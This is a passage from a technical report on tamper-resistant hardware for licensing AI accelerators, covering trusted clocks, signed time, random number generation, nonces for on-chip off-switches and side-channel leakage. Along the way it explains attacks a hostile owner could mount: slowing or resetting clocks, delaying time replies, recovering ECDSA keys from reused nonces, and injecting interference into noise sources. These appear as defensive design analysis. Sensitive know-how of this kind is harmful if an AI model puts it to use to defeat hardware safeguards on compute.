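Petrie's meter counts a chip's cycles rather than calendar days. Every AI chip can do this, and the meter needs no battery because it only has to run while the chip does. But an owner can save up unused time, so a 90-day allowance lasts 180 days if the chip is on half the time. Worse, an owner could leave 10,000 licensed accelerators switched off until a rule they disliked was introduced, then run them at full speed for 90 days under the old rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

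A real-time clock prevents operators from saving up unused time, because it advances whether or not the accelerator is working. But it must keep running without mains power, and it gives attackers another component to tamper with.

The best licence would use both limits and end at whichever came first, such as 31 March or 90 days' worth of cycles. As long as the clock was accurate, the date would stop the owner from saving unused cycles for later. If the owner froze the clock, the cycle limit would still end the licence after 90 days of full-speed work. Adding the cycle limit would require little extra, since any device that can enforce a licence already has something it can count.

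The secure processor must count cycles that reflect the accelerator's work. If it counted only its own cycles, an owner could slow it while the accelerator ran at full speed. Petrie expects that AI chips have several internal clocks that a designer could compare, and proposes that the chip discard the remaining allowance if the readings disagree.

### Stopped, slowed and reset clocks

Ordinary clock inaccuracy hardly matters. A cheap quartz crystal might gain or lose 20 parts per million, which is about 10.5 minutes over a year or two and a half minutes over a 90-day licence. Paying for a more accurate crystal would therefore add almost nothing to security.

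Deliberate interference can do far more damage:

| Interference | Effect on a 90-day licence | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the clock | It never expires | A second oscillator that detects missing ticks, and a limit on cycles |
| Slowing the clock by 32.5% | It lasts 133 days | Comparing independent oscillators |
| Resetting the clock to an earlier date | It starts again | A stored record of the latest trusted time |
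| Cutting off all its power, including the battery | The device loses the date | A flag that marks the time as untrusted |
| Setting the clock forward | It expires at once, which helps a saboteur | Agreement between several time authorities |

The first defence is to put the real-time clock inside the area that the tamper sensors protect. The August 2024 memo on flexHEG calls for this, and for resistance to attacks aimed specifically at clocks. Petrie and colleagues point out that the secure processor needs a battery and sensors anyway, so the clock could share them.

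According to Arm, an oscillator built into the chip is hard to alter or stop without opening the chip, but an attacker can easily alter or stop an external crystal or clock circuit. If that threat matters, Arm requires hardware that monitors the external source and reports when its frequency leaves the acceptable range. Arm also requires that only trusted software can control the clock source or set the time.

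A sensible design would keep time with an external quartz crystal, which is usually more accurate, and check it against an internal oscillator, which is better protected. The permitted difference between the two limits how much extra time an owner can gain. *Triad* (2023) describes a time service for trusted execution environments that makes a similar comparison and shuts down the program if two measures of time differ by more than 5%. With that tolerance, an owner could stretch a 90-day licence to almost 95 days, which a regulator could probably accept. A specification that says only that the device "monitors its clock" does not set this limit.

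Resetting is easier to prevent. The device stores the latest time it has trusted and refuses any earlier time. Commercial software licensing already uses this method. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes a virtual clock that stops customers from extending a licence by setting their computer's date back. Thales says the virtual clock gives less control than the real-time clocks in some of its hardware keys. A stored time can only rule out earlier dates, so a device that has been off for six months cannot use it to work out how long it was off.

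Arm requires the device to mark its clock's time as untrusted when the clock first receives power, and after any power interruption, until trusted software sets the time. Arm also requires every part of the clock to share one power supply. If the flag that marks the time as valid had its own supply, an owner could cut power to the counter alone, and the clock would show the wrong date but still appear valid.

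The clock in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, does not meet these needs. Petrie and colleagues include TPMs among the existing designs that might serve as a minimal secure processor. But under the current specification, TPM 2.0, the clock advances only while the chip has power. If an owner switched the machine off for 60 days out of 90, the clock would record only 30. An attacker can also configure a TPM's clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow, according to *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025). A supplier who bases a secure processor on a TPM therefore needs to add a separate real-time clock.

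### Attacks on time in trusted execution environments

Software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) faces a similar opponent, because the machine's owner controls the operating system around it. Intel's SGX environment included a trusted-time function, but Intel deprecated the function in 2020, and researchers have been trying to build a replacement.

Triad links protected programs on several machines. Each program keeps time with a counter in its own machine's processor. The operating system could alter that counter while the program is paused, so after every interruption the program requests the time from the others. It contacts an outside time server only if none of them can provide the time.

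*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) presents a public version of this closed-source system and identifies two serious flaws. First, Triad measured its counter's speed using message exchanges that lasted about a second. Attackers could not read or alter the encrypted messages, but they could make the clock run fast or slow by selectively delaying them. Second, a program always adopted a later time from another machine, so one machine with a fast clock could push honest machines' clocks arbitrarily far into the future, and those machines would then mislead others.

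Local checks did not help. The researchers counted how many simple instructions a processor completed in about five milliseconds. Apart from two outliers, the count hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in about 632,000. This consistency makes sudden changes in the counter easy to detect, but it does not show how many real seconds a tick represents, which is what the attackers had distorted.

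*TriHaRd* corrects both flaws. Its programs measure their clock speed over a longer period, such as 100 seconds, and then make only small adjustments. They use other machines only to check their clocks, not to set them. This design tolerates an attacker who controls fewer than half of the machines, and keeps drift within 15 parts per million, or 1.3 seconds a day. In the tests of Triad, clocks drifted by about 110 parts per million even without an attack.

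The limit of one half is a serious problem for AI governance, because a data centre's owner controls all the machines in it. Comparing clocks between neighbouring secure processors would help against a remote intruder who had taken over a few hosts, but the owner could interfere with every host in the same way. The second flaw in Triad is still a useful warning, because if secure processors adopted the latest time any neighbour reported, an intruder who corrupted one could make every licence in the data centre expire.

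Newer TEEs that protect whole virtual machines, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, also guard the processor's time counter against the software that manages the host. Bettinger and colleagues note that these systems require users to trust much more code. A protected counter is useful for timing short intervals, but it does not keep the date through a power cut.

### Signed time from outside

A secure processor has to get the date from somewhere when it is first set up and after its clock loses power. Computers usually use the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The device notes when it sends a request (T₁) and when the reply arrives (T₄), and the server notes when it receives the request (T₂) and replies (T₃). The device then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's:

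offset = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

This formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, so an attacker who delays one message shifts the estimated offset by half the added delay. Suppose the device's clock is correct and each message takes 10 milliseconds, but an attacker holds the reply back for 2 seconds. If T₁ is 0, then T₂ and T₃ are both 10 milliseconds and T₄ is 2,020 milliseconds. The estimated offset is −1,000 milliseconds, so the device sets its correct clock back by a second.

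Authentication does not remove this error, because an attacker can still hold back a genuine reply. Network Time Security (NTS) adds cryptographic protection to NTP, and Roughtime is a separate protocol in which a server signs the time together with the client's nonce. Both can stop an attacker from forging a reply, and the nonce stops them from reusing an old one.

For licences, the device can make delay useless to the owner by assuming the latest time consistent with the reply. It sends the server a nonce and starts a timer. If the reply is stamped noon and the exchange took three hours by the timer, the server signed the reply during those three hours, so the true time is now between noon and 3 p.m. The device sets its clock to 3 p.m. An owner who delays the reply only makes the licence expire sooner. If a later exchange takes two seconds, the device can safely correct its clock backwards.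 The timer must be trustworthy during the exchange, so the device should discard the nonce if it loses power.

This method also works in an isolated data centre. An operator can carry the nonce out and bring the signed reply back the next day, leaving the clock at most a day fast. A facility that only receives a one-way broadcast of signed times has weaker protection. Each broadcast shows that the time is at least as late as the time it states, so the device can move its clock forward to match, but an owner can stop passing the broadcasts on. The device's own clock then has to count down the licence period.

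A single authority that signs the time could stop the accelerators by signing a date ten years ahead, which would make every licence expire. If the clock could never be set back, the damage might be permanent. Instead, the parties to an agreement could each run a time server, and the device could use the median of five signed values. Anyone trying to push the clock outside the range of the honest servers' values would then need to control three of the five servers. The device should also require extra signatures before accepting a jump of more than a few days.

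After a complete loss of power, it would be safest for a device to refuse all work until it receives a signed time, but a failure affecting 10,000 devices could then leave a data centre idle for hours. The device could instead allow a short grace period, such as 24 hours of use, and deduct it from the cycles left on the licence. The deduction must survive further power cuts, or an owner could cut the power every day and run on grace periods forever.

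### Timing a location check

O'Gara and colleagues see location reporting as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to a restricted buyer, which could make it easier to comply with export controls. In the speed-of-light check described earlier, a round trip of one millisecond means the device is within about 100 kilometres of the landmark server.

The server has to do the timing because an owner could slow the device's clock to make a distant server seem close. A chip sold only for location verification therefore doesn't need a real-time clock.

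The device can keep its signing time from widening that radius by preparing a secret random value in advance. When the server's nonce arrives, the device immediately returns a simple combination of the nonce and the secret value. The server times only this reply, and the device signs a record of the exchange afterwards. Nobody closer to the server can answer first, because only the device knows the secret value.

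Indirect cable routes make honest devices look farther away than they are. A device that is 300 kilometres from the landmark but connected to it by 600 kilometres of cable can prove only that it is within 600 kilometres. More landmarks would help, and the flexHEG memo also suggests satellite timing signals as an optional feature.

### Acceptance tests

An evaluator should run these tests on finished devices with the settings the supplier intends to ship.

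| Test | Result to require |
|---|---|
| Run a sample of devices for 30 days across the data centre's temperature range | Every clock is within 52 seconds of the true time, if the specification allows 20 parts per million |
| Speed up, slow down and stop any external clock source | The device reports a fault within a stated time, and the supplier states the largest change that escapes detection |
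| Cut the main power for two weeks | The clock keeps the date, and the two weeks count towards the licence's expiry |
| Cut all power, including the battery | The device marks its time as untrusted and does not resume under the old date |
| Repeat the total power cut many times | The combined grace periods never exceed the cycles left on the licence |
| Offer the device old time replies and used licences | It rejects all of them |
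| Delay genuine time replies by seconds, hours and days | The clock never falls behind the true time |
| Have one time authority sign a date ten years ahead | The clock does not move |
| Let a licence expire during a training run on many accelerators | The device gives its warning, stops the accelerator on time and keeps it stopped after a restart |
| Set the date beyond 19 January 2038, when some systems that store seconds in 32 bits run out of numbers | The clock and the licence checks continue to work |
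| Restart 1,000 devices at once with untrusted clocks | All of them obtain a signed time before their grace periods end |

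## Generating randomness an owner cannot predict or steer

A signed time reply proves the date only if the device has never sent the same nonce before. Licence requests need fresh nonces for the same reason, and much of the secure processor's other work needs numbers that the owner cannot guess.

| Use of random numbers | What an owner could gain |
|---|---|
| Keys for encrypted links | Predicting a key lets extra accelerators join a group, or lets the owner forge receipts |
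| Nonces in licence and time requests | A repeated nonce makes an old licence or time reply valid again |
| Signatures | A predicted or repeated number reveals the device's private key |
| Choosing which computations to spot-check | The owner can do those honestly and cheat on the rest |
| Initial model weights | Prediction gains little, but an owner who chooses the weights can start from a partly trained model |

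For the last of these uses, Petrie and colleagues suggested that the secure processor could write random weights directly into the accelerator's memory. That is easier than checking whether weights supplied by the owner are random or left over from an earlier run.

An owner can sometimes steer a random choice without predicting it. Suppose the device picks 10 of 1,000 steps to check, and the owner has cheated in 500 of the 1,000. If the owner can see the choice and restart the device before the check, about a thousand restarts should produce a choice that contains only honest steps. To prevent this, the accelerator should have to submit a hash of its results before the device chooses. The device should then store its choice in secure memory, so that a restart resumes the same check.

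In most products, the owner wants the random numbers to be good. A bank has no reason to overheat its own security device, disturb its power supply or restart it a million times. The owner of an AI accelerator might do all three, and can record every number the device sends out. But the owner also needs some of the device's random numbers to stay secret from the authority and the manufacturer, because the link keys made from them protect the owner's model weights.

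### From electrical noise to a key

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random source is to an attacker. A well-designed generator collects it and uses it in four stages:

1. A noise source turns a physical process into raw bits. One common type is the ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose signal flips endlessly between 0 and 1. Heat makes each flip arrive slightly early or late, so a circuit that samples the loop gets partly unpredictable bits.
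2. Health tests check the raw bits and raise an alarm if the source seems to have failed.
3. Conditioning compresses many raw bits into fewer, usually with a hash function, so that each remaining bit carries more entropy.
4. A deterministic generator takes the result as a seed and expands it into as many numbers as the device needs.

Only the first stage creates entropy. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* warns that no other component can compensate for a noise source that fails. If an owner knew the seed, they could calculate every number the deterministic generator produced, even though the numbers would look normal.

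OpenTitan's *ENTROPY_SRC HWIP Technical Specification* describes an open design for the second and third stages. By default, the hardware tests 2,048 raw bits and compresses them into a 384-bit seed. At the 50,000 raw bits per second that OpenTitan assumes for its main chip, collecting those bits takes about 41 milliseconds. The seed is fully random as long as each raw bit carries at least 0.375 bits of entropy, for a total of 768 bits, twice the length of the seed. The designers left this margin because health tests cannot measure entropy exactly.

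OpenTitan's open design provides only an interface for the noise source. The company that builds the chip has to supply the source itself, so an auditor could read all of the published code without examining the one component that creates entropy.

Two sets of standards cover the whole chain. In NIST's SP 800-90 series, Part A covers deterministic generators, Part B covers noise sources and Part C explains how to combine them. Part C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025), completed the series in September 2025. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes AIS 20/31, whose current version, from September 2024, defines seven classes of generator by the properties they must have. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (2026), by Barker, Kelsey and colleagues at the two agencies, matches each NIST design to the most similar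 German class.

| Source of the seed | NIST design | Closest AIS 20/31 class | Suitability for a secure processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another generator outside the device | RBG1 | DRG.3 | Poor: whoever supplies the seed can calculate the output |
| System data, such as timings | RBG2(NP) | NTG.1 | Poor: the owner may influence the data |
| A physical noise source, used on demand | RBG2(P) | DRG.4 | Good |
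| A physical noise source, used continuously | RBG3(RS) | PTG.3 | Best |

DRG.4 also requires fresh entropy after every 2¹⁷ bits (16 kilobytes) of output. If an owner read the generator's internal state once, they could predict its output only until the next refresh. NIST is revising part A, according to ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026), so a contract should name the version of each standard.

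### How many raw bits a key needs

Both sets of standards use min-entropy, which is based on an attacker's best single guess. If the most likely output has probability p_max, the min-entropy in bits is:

H = −log₂(p_max)

A fair coin has p_max = 0.5, so H = 1. A raw bit that is 1 with probability 0.6 has H = −log₂(0.6) = 0.737. A 256-bit key needs 256 bits of entropy, so the device must collect at least 348 raw bits (256 / 0.737 = 347.4). An attacker's best guess is that all 348 are 1s, which is correct with probability 0.6³⁴⁸, slightly less than 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

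Shannon entropy, a more familiar measure, describes the average case instead of the best guess. For this source, 264 raw bits have only about 195 bits of min-entropy, although they would appear to be enough at 0.971 bits of Shannon entropy per raw bit. AIS 20/31 allows Shannon entropy under suitable conditions for all but one of its classes, so a buyer should check which measure a supplier's figure uses.

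The calculation above also assumes that the bits are independent. Suppose a source produces equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but each bit has a 90% chance of repeating the previous one. An attacker who knows the previous bit can guess the next one correctly 90% of the time, so each bit provides −log₂(0.9), or about 0.152, bits of entropy, and a 256-bit key needs about 1,700 raw bits. Counting only the proportion of 0s and 1s would give a full bit of entropy for each raw bit.

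### Detecting a failed source

NIST's simplest health test, the repetition count test, raises an alarm when the same value appears too many times in a row. The cutoff depends on the source's entropy and on α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm on each sample:

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For the source with H = 0.737 and α = 2⁻²⁰, which NIST uses in its examples, C = 1 + ⌈27.1⌉ = 29, so the test fails the source after 29 identical bits in a row.

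This cutoff is too strict for a device that runs all the time. At 50,000 bits per second, a healthy source of this kind would produce 29 consecutive 1s about every two minutes. NIST recommends values of α between 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰. At α = 2⁻⁴⁰, the cutoff rises to 56, and one device would raise a false alarm about every four years. An owner of 10,000 devices would still see six or seven false alarms a day, so a single alarm should not stop an accelerator. By default, OpenTitan's hardware stops supplying random numbers only after two test windows in a row fail.

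NIST's other standard test, the adaptive proportion test, checks for bias. For a source of single bits, it takes one bit and counts how often the same value appears in a window of 1,024 bits. With H = 0.737 and α = 2⁻²⁰, the cutoff is 689, while the more common value appears about 614 times on average. OpenTitan adds a test that counts how often consecutive bits differ, which detects a source that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. Such a source is unbiased but has almost no entropy.

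A supplier that cautiously understates its source's entropy can accidentally weaken these tests. If a source has 0.95 bits of entropy per raw bit but the supplier claims only 0.5, the repetition cutoff at α = 2⁻²⁰ rises from 23 to 41. The low claim is safe for calculating key lengths, but it lets a much worse source pass the health tests. Hill notes in *The SP800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* that NIST allows suppliers to base the cutoffs on the entropy they observe, which usually makes the tests more sensitive.

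A sound design can also ship with unsafe settings. OpenTitan has three that an evaluator should check:

- **Quick start:** after a reset, the hardware can supply a first seed from only 384 raw bits, without conditioning. Its health tests aim to confirm at least 80 bits of entropy, far too few for a 256-bit key. The hardware labels such seeds, and the firmware should never use them for keys or nonces.
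- **Firmware override:** firmware can turn off the health tests and insert bits of its own. The manufacturer should disable this permanently.
- **Test thresholds:** setting a threshold to its maximum turns that test off. To save on silicon, the designers left these settings without hardware protection and expect firmware to reread them periodically.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches, the small security blocks spread across an accelerator, depend heavily on random nonces. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and works as follows:

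1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block draws a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is permanently wired into its circuits. If the licence matches its nonce, the block increases its allowance.
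5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

To use the chip without permission, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. The blocks contain no secrets worth extracting, but the nonce is the only thing that prevents an owner from reusing an old licence.

The nonce must therefore be long. Suppose nonces had only 32 bits and an owner had stored 1,000 old licences that a block would accept. At each restart, the chance that the new nonce matches one of them is 1,000 / 2³², so the owner should expect to need about 4.3 million restarts, which would take about 50 days at one per second. With 128-bit nonces, the attack would be infeasible because the owner would need about 3.4 × 10³⁵ restarts.

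Petrie estimates the chance that a 128-bit nonce matches any earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, after five years of twice-daily licences for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. (Those inputs give 3.65 trillion licences rather than the 36 trillion in the paper, so the chance is ten times smaller still.)

Many blocks add protection if their generators are independent. Even with 32-bit nonces, getting two particular blocks to match at the same restart would take about 18 trillion attempts. But extreme cold or interference on a shared power supply could affect every ring oscillator on the chip at once. If each bit of a 128-bit nonce carried only a quarter of a bit of entropy, the nonce would be about as easy to match as a random 32-bit one.

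Petrie suggests combining several noise sources in each block and including some blocks that need no random numbers. Those blocks would build each nonce from their own identity and a counter in one-time programmable memory. Daily licences for five years would use about 2,000 bits of that memory. Writing to the memory requires a voltage from outside the block, which an owner might cut off to freeze the counter. The block should therefore confirm that the counter has advanced before it accepts a licence.

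Counters could also reassure the owner, who can check a counter before sending it but cannot tell a random number from an encrypted fragment of their own data. A full set of nonces is about 10 kilobytes, so at one set a day, a malicious chip would need about 270,000 years to leak a terabyte of weights through nonces. However, it could leak a 32-byte encryption key in one message.

### Signatures that reveal the private key

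The elliptic-curve signature algorithm ECDSA needs a new secret random number, k, for every signature. If a device signs two different messages with the same k, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate its private key.

Call the private key d and the hash of the message z. The device calculates a value r from k and public constants, and then a second value, s:

s = (z + r·d) / k  (mod n)

Here n is a large public number, and "mod n" means that the arithmetic wraps around at n, as hours do on a clock. The signature consists of r and s. An observer knows z, r and s but not d or k, and cannot find two unknowns from one equation.

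If the device reuses k, then r is also the same, and the observer has two equations:

s₁·k = z₁ + r·d  (mod n)
s₂·k = z₂ + r·d  (mod n)

Subtracting one from the other removes d:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)  (mod n)

Putting k back into the first equation gives the private key:

d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r  (mod n)

As a toy example, let n = 101, d = 37, k = 12 and r = 50, with all arithmetic mod 101. Messages with hashes 20 and 65 then have s values of 38 and 67. An observer can calculate k = (20 − 65) / (38 − 67) = 12, then d = (38 × 12 − 20) / 50 = 37.

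In December 2010, hackers showed that Sony had used the same secret number k in its PlayStation 3 software signatures, which exposed the private key. A few predictable bits of k in each of many signatures may also reveal the key. An owner can collect signatures by requesting as many attestations as a secure processor will sign.

The usual remedy is to calculate k from the private key and the message, so that different messages get different values even if the noise source fails. Mixing in fresh randomness gives some protection against glitches. Auditors can also search their records for repeated values of r.

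### Why fast links need counters

AES-GCM is a common method of encrypting data on fast links, and Nvidia's H100 already has dedicated circuits for it. The sender encrypts each packet with a key and a nonce, which is usually 96 bits long. If two packets share both, an eavesdropper can combine them to cancel out the encryption and see how their contents differ. The repeat can also let an attacker forge packets, which might include a secure processor's receipts for computation.

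NIST therefore allows at most 2³² random nonces per key. Petrie and colleagues put the traffic from one accelerator at more than 900 gigabytes per second. With 4-kilobyte packets, a link reaches the limit in:

2³² × 4,096 bytes / (900 × 10⁹ bytes per second) ≈ 20 seconds

The chance of a repeat at that point is about one in nine billion, but it grows with the square of the number of packets. After a day with the same key, the chance is 0.2%, so an operator with 10,000 such links can expect about 23 repeats a day.

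Changing keys every 20 seconds is possible, but a counter is simpler. If 32 bits of the nonce identify the sender and the other 64 count its packets, the counter won't repeat for about 2,700 years at this speed. Using a counter also avoids generating 21 billion random bits per second. Accelerators that share a key must have different sender numbers, or their first packets will use the same nonce. The devices must also agree on a new random key after every restart, because the counter may begin again at zero.

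### Interference and false success signals

In 2009, Theodore Markettos and Simon Moore of the University of Cambridge published a physical attack on ring oscillators. They added a signal to a chip's power supply, and the oscillators synchronized with it. This removed most of the tiny irregularities that supplied the entropy. On one secure microcontroller, the attack reduced the number of likely values for a random number from 2⁶⁴ to about 3,300.

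The designer of a secure processor should filter the noise source's power supply and use more than one kind of source. The health tests also need to detect when an oscillator is following an outside signal, because it may still produce a changing, balanced stream of bits. NIST requires suppliers to document the ways they suspect a source could fail and to include tests for them, and says these should include failures an attacker might cause.

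Programs use the processor instruction RDSEED to request a random number, and the processor sets a flag to show whether the request succeeded. A 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors could make two forms of the instruction return zero too often while the flag indicated success. Software that trusted the flag could have used those zeros in a key. The 64-bit form worked correctly, so testing only that form would have missed the problem.

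AMD first published its bulletin on 23 October 2025, after someone reported the bug publicly on a Linux mailing list. A fix for one server product line was available by 28 October, but fixes for some other products did not arrive until late December. In the meantime, AMD advised using the 64-bit form or treating every zero as a failure. A secure processor should likewise check numbers where it uses them, as well as at the noise source. OpenTitan's hardware compares part of each delivered seed with earlier output to detect repeats.

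As a further precaution that adds almost no overhead, the device could create its seed at every start by hashing together fresh noise, a secret number unique to that device and a monotonic counter. If the noise source failed completely, the counter would still prevent the seed from repeating, and the secret would prevent the owner from guessing it. The device should still stop when it detects the failure, because anyone who learned the secret could then predict every number it generates.

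### Testing a finished generator

Evaluators need raw bits from the noise source, because conditioning makes even a poor source look random. NIST lets manufacturers restrict this access to a test mode. For a secure processor, evaluators should take chips at random from the production line before the manufacturer closes the test logic.

| Test | Result to require |
|---|---|
| Measure raw noise at the limits of temperature and supply voltage | Entropy stays above the minimum that the design assumes |
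| Add interference to the power supply | Entropy stays above the minimum, or the device stops |
| Replace the noise with all 0s, then with alternating bits | The device issues no keys, nonces or signatures |
| Request a key immediately after power-on | The device waits until the full start-up tests have passed |
| Restart devices a million times in total | No nonce appears twice |
| Try to disable the health tests or insert chosen bits through firmware | Production devices refuse |
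| Compare r in all collected ECDSA signatures | No value appears twice |
| Cut the power during an encrypted transfer | The devices agree on a new key before sending more data |

Passing a statistical test does not show that a generator is secure. Saarinen's *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* examines 15 tests from an older NIST publication, which some developers still use as evidence of security. The NIST publication includes several example generators that pass the tests but are easy to break. In one, each new bit depends only on the previous bit and the bit 127 places back, so anyone who has seen 127 consecutive bits can predict all the rest. The raw bits from a good physical source would usually fail the same tests because they are slightly biased.

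Counting repeated nonces also fails to catch some generators with too little entropy. If nonces had only 32 bits of entropy, a million of them would contain about 116 matching pairs. With 64 bits, which is still far below what the design requires, there would almost certainly be none.

Barker and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can only be a "sanity check" on an entropy estimate. The main evidence should be a stochastic model, which describes mathematically how the physical process produces unpredictable bits and what could reduce their entropy. Evaluators can then test whether the source behaves as the model predicts. AIS 20/31 requires such a model for physical sources, whereas Saarinen notes that NIST only suggests one. A specification for a secure processor should require a stochastic model that covers the voltages, temperatures and interference a hostile owner could create.

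For a NIST certificate, the company that submits the generator collects the test data under normal operating conditions, and NIST assumes that the developer has made a "good-faith effort". A dishonest manufacturer could submit output from a better generator than the one it sells, so parties to an agreement should collect their own data from chips they have chosen.

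## Doing cryptography without leaking the keys

An owner who cannot predict a chip's secret numbers may still be able to work them out by measuring the chip. The time it takes to compute, the current it draws and the weak electromagnetic field it gives off can all vary with the numbers it is handling, so a chip can leak its key even when it runs a sound algorithm correctly.

Only operations that use a secret can leak it. These include signing an attestation, decrypting a link key and encrypting traffic between accelerators. Checking licences or firmware doesn't carry this risk because it needs only public keys.

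The owner of an accelerator has its secure processor for years and can request as many signatures as it will produce, whereas a thief with a stolen bank card has only until the customer cancels it. More measurements make a leak easier to detect, because averaging *N* of them reduces random noise by a factor of √*N*. Averaging 10,000 measurements reduces the noise to the level of a leak 100 times fainter than the noise in a single measurement. At one signature per second, an owner could collect 7.8 million measurements in 90 days, enough to do the same for a leak 2,800 times fainter than that noise.

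### One secret multiplication

To make an elliptic-curve signature, a chip multiplies a fixed starting value, P, by a secret number. A simple program does this one bit at a time. It doubles a running total for every bit, and if the bit is 1 it also adds P. If the secret number is 13, or 1101 in binary, the program works as follows:

| Secret bit | After doubling | After adding P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | P |
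| 1 | 2P | 3P |
| 0 | 6P | No addition |
| 1 | 12P | 13P |

If each doubling or addition takes a millisecond, the multiplication takes seven milliseconds. Four of the seven operations are doublings and the other three are additions, so anyone who times the multiplication knows that three of the four bits are 1s, which leaves four possible numbers out of 16.

A recording of the chip's power use can reveal more, because doubling and adding usually draw current in different patterns. An attacker who sees the sequence double-add, double-add, double, double-add can read the bits 1101 from a single run. A small antenna held near the chip can pick up similar patterns without any connection to the power supply.

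The program could instead perform the addition for every bit and discard the result when the bit is 0, so every four-bit number takes eight milliseconds. The chip's power use can still leak information about the number. Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, explains that a chip uses power when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back. Replacing 0000 with 0111 changes three bits, while replacing it with 0001 changes only one, so the current depends on the data even when the timing is constant.

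### Defences and their costs

Constant-time code performs the same steps whatever the secret is. It stops timing leaks, but every operation takes as long as the slowest case. Programmers also have to check the compiled program, because a compiler may put back a shortcut they removed.

Masking protects a secret by splitting it into random shares. Suppose the secret A is 1011. The chip draws a random number, 0110, and stores it as the share A₀. The other share, A₁, is 1101, the XOR of the secret and the random number. XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Each share on its own is random, so measuring only one reveals nothing about A.

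Now suppose the chip needs the XOR of A and another secret, B, which is 0101 and which it has split into 1100 and 1001. It works on each pair of shares separately:

X₀ = A₀ ⊕ B₀ = 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 1010

X₁ = A₁ ⊕ B₁ = 1101 ⊕ 1001 = 0100

Combining X₀ and X₁ gives 1110, which is the XOR of A and B, but the chip never had to handle A or B whole.

Other operations require more computation. To compute an AND, which gives 1 only when both bits are 1, the chip must combine every share of A with every share of B. This produces four partial results with two shares and nine with three, and it requires fresh random bits. However, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares.

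Masking adds especially high overhead to quantum-resistant algorithms. Saarinen notes that older algorithms have essentially one step to protect, whereas ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, can need a dozen different masked circuits. Adams Bridge is the accelerator for quantum-resistant algorithms in the open-source Caliptra design. Microsoft engineers Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut report in *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection* that its masked design has a sixfold area overhead and takes 37% longer to sign with ML-DSA. Protecting Caliptra's elliptic-curve circuit had a negligible effect on its area.

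Shuffling performs independent operations in a random order, so that an attacker does not know which moment in a recording belongs to which operation. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a fully random order of *S* operations multiplies the measurements needed for an attack by about *S*², or about 4,000 for 64 operations. Some designs save circuitry by keeping a fixed order and choosing only the starting point at random. With 64 operations, this allows only 64 orders, and an attacker who identifies one operation knows where all the others are.

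A designer can also limit how often the chip uses a key. A device that signs one attestation a day makes only 3,650 signatures in ten years. The count needs protection from rollback, and the limit should be daily, because an intruder could exhaust a lifetime limit and leave the device unable to attest.

Such a limit does not stop attacks that need very few measurements. In *Single-Trace Side-Channel Attacks on CRYSTALS-Dilithium*, Wang, Ngo and colleagues describe an attack that uses a single recording of a device signing with Dilithium, the scheme on which ML-DSA is based. They trained a deep-learning model to recognise parts of the secret key as the signing program unpacked it. An owner with 10,000 identical chips has plenty of devices for training such a model.

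Designers also can't limit how often the keys that protect fast links are used. At 900 gigabytes per second, a link encrypts about 56 billion 16-byte blocks per second. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour dedicated encryption hardware, which can be designed to leak less than software does. Such a circuit can also process many blocks at once, which makes any one block's signal harder to isolate. But nobody can patch a flawed circuit after manufacture. Electronic Design's *Building an Efficient Side-Channel-Resilient Post-Quantum Root-of-Trust Design* describes how OpenTitan divides ML-DSA between hardware and software, so at least the software part should be patchable.

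### What the t-test can detect

Evaluators usually look for leaks with a statistical test called test vector leakage assessment. They record the chip's power use many times with the same secret, then many times with a new random secret each time. For each moment in the recordings, they calculate:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average power in each group, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of recordings. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the power use probably depends on the secret.

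The result depends heavily on the number of recordings. Suppose the two averages differ by 0.1 units and the standard deviation in each group is 2. With 10,000 recordings per group, t = 0.1 / √(4/10,000 + 4/10,000) = 3.5, so the chip passes. With 100,000 per group, t = 11.2 and the same chip fails. A specification must therefore state how many recordings to use. For a device that signs on request, the number should be in the millions, because a patient owner could collect that many.

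Long operations also produce false alarms. A harmless moment exceeds the threshold about seven times in a million, and an average ML-DSA signature on Adams Bridge takes 139,150 clock cycles, according to Saarinen. With one reading per cycle, an evaluator should expect about one false alarm per test. The evaluator can then repeat the test with new recordings to see whether the same moment fails again.

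A pass means less than suppliers tend to imply in their slides. The basic test compares averages, so it can miss leaks that appear only when an attacker combines measurements of two shares. The test also covers only the operations the evaluators recorded, on the chip they used. A prototype on a reprogrammable chip may leak differently from the finished product.

Failing the test does not prove that an attack is practical either, since the leak may be too small to reveal a key. The leak can even be harmless, as when the test detects public values instead of the secret. This may happen with ML-DSA, whose secret key includes some public values, if those values differ between the two groups.

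### How certified chips leaked their keys

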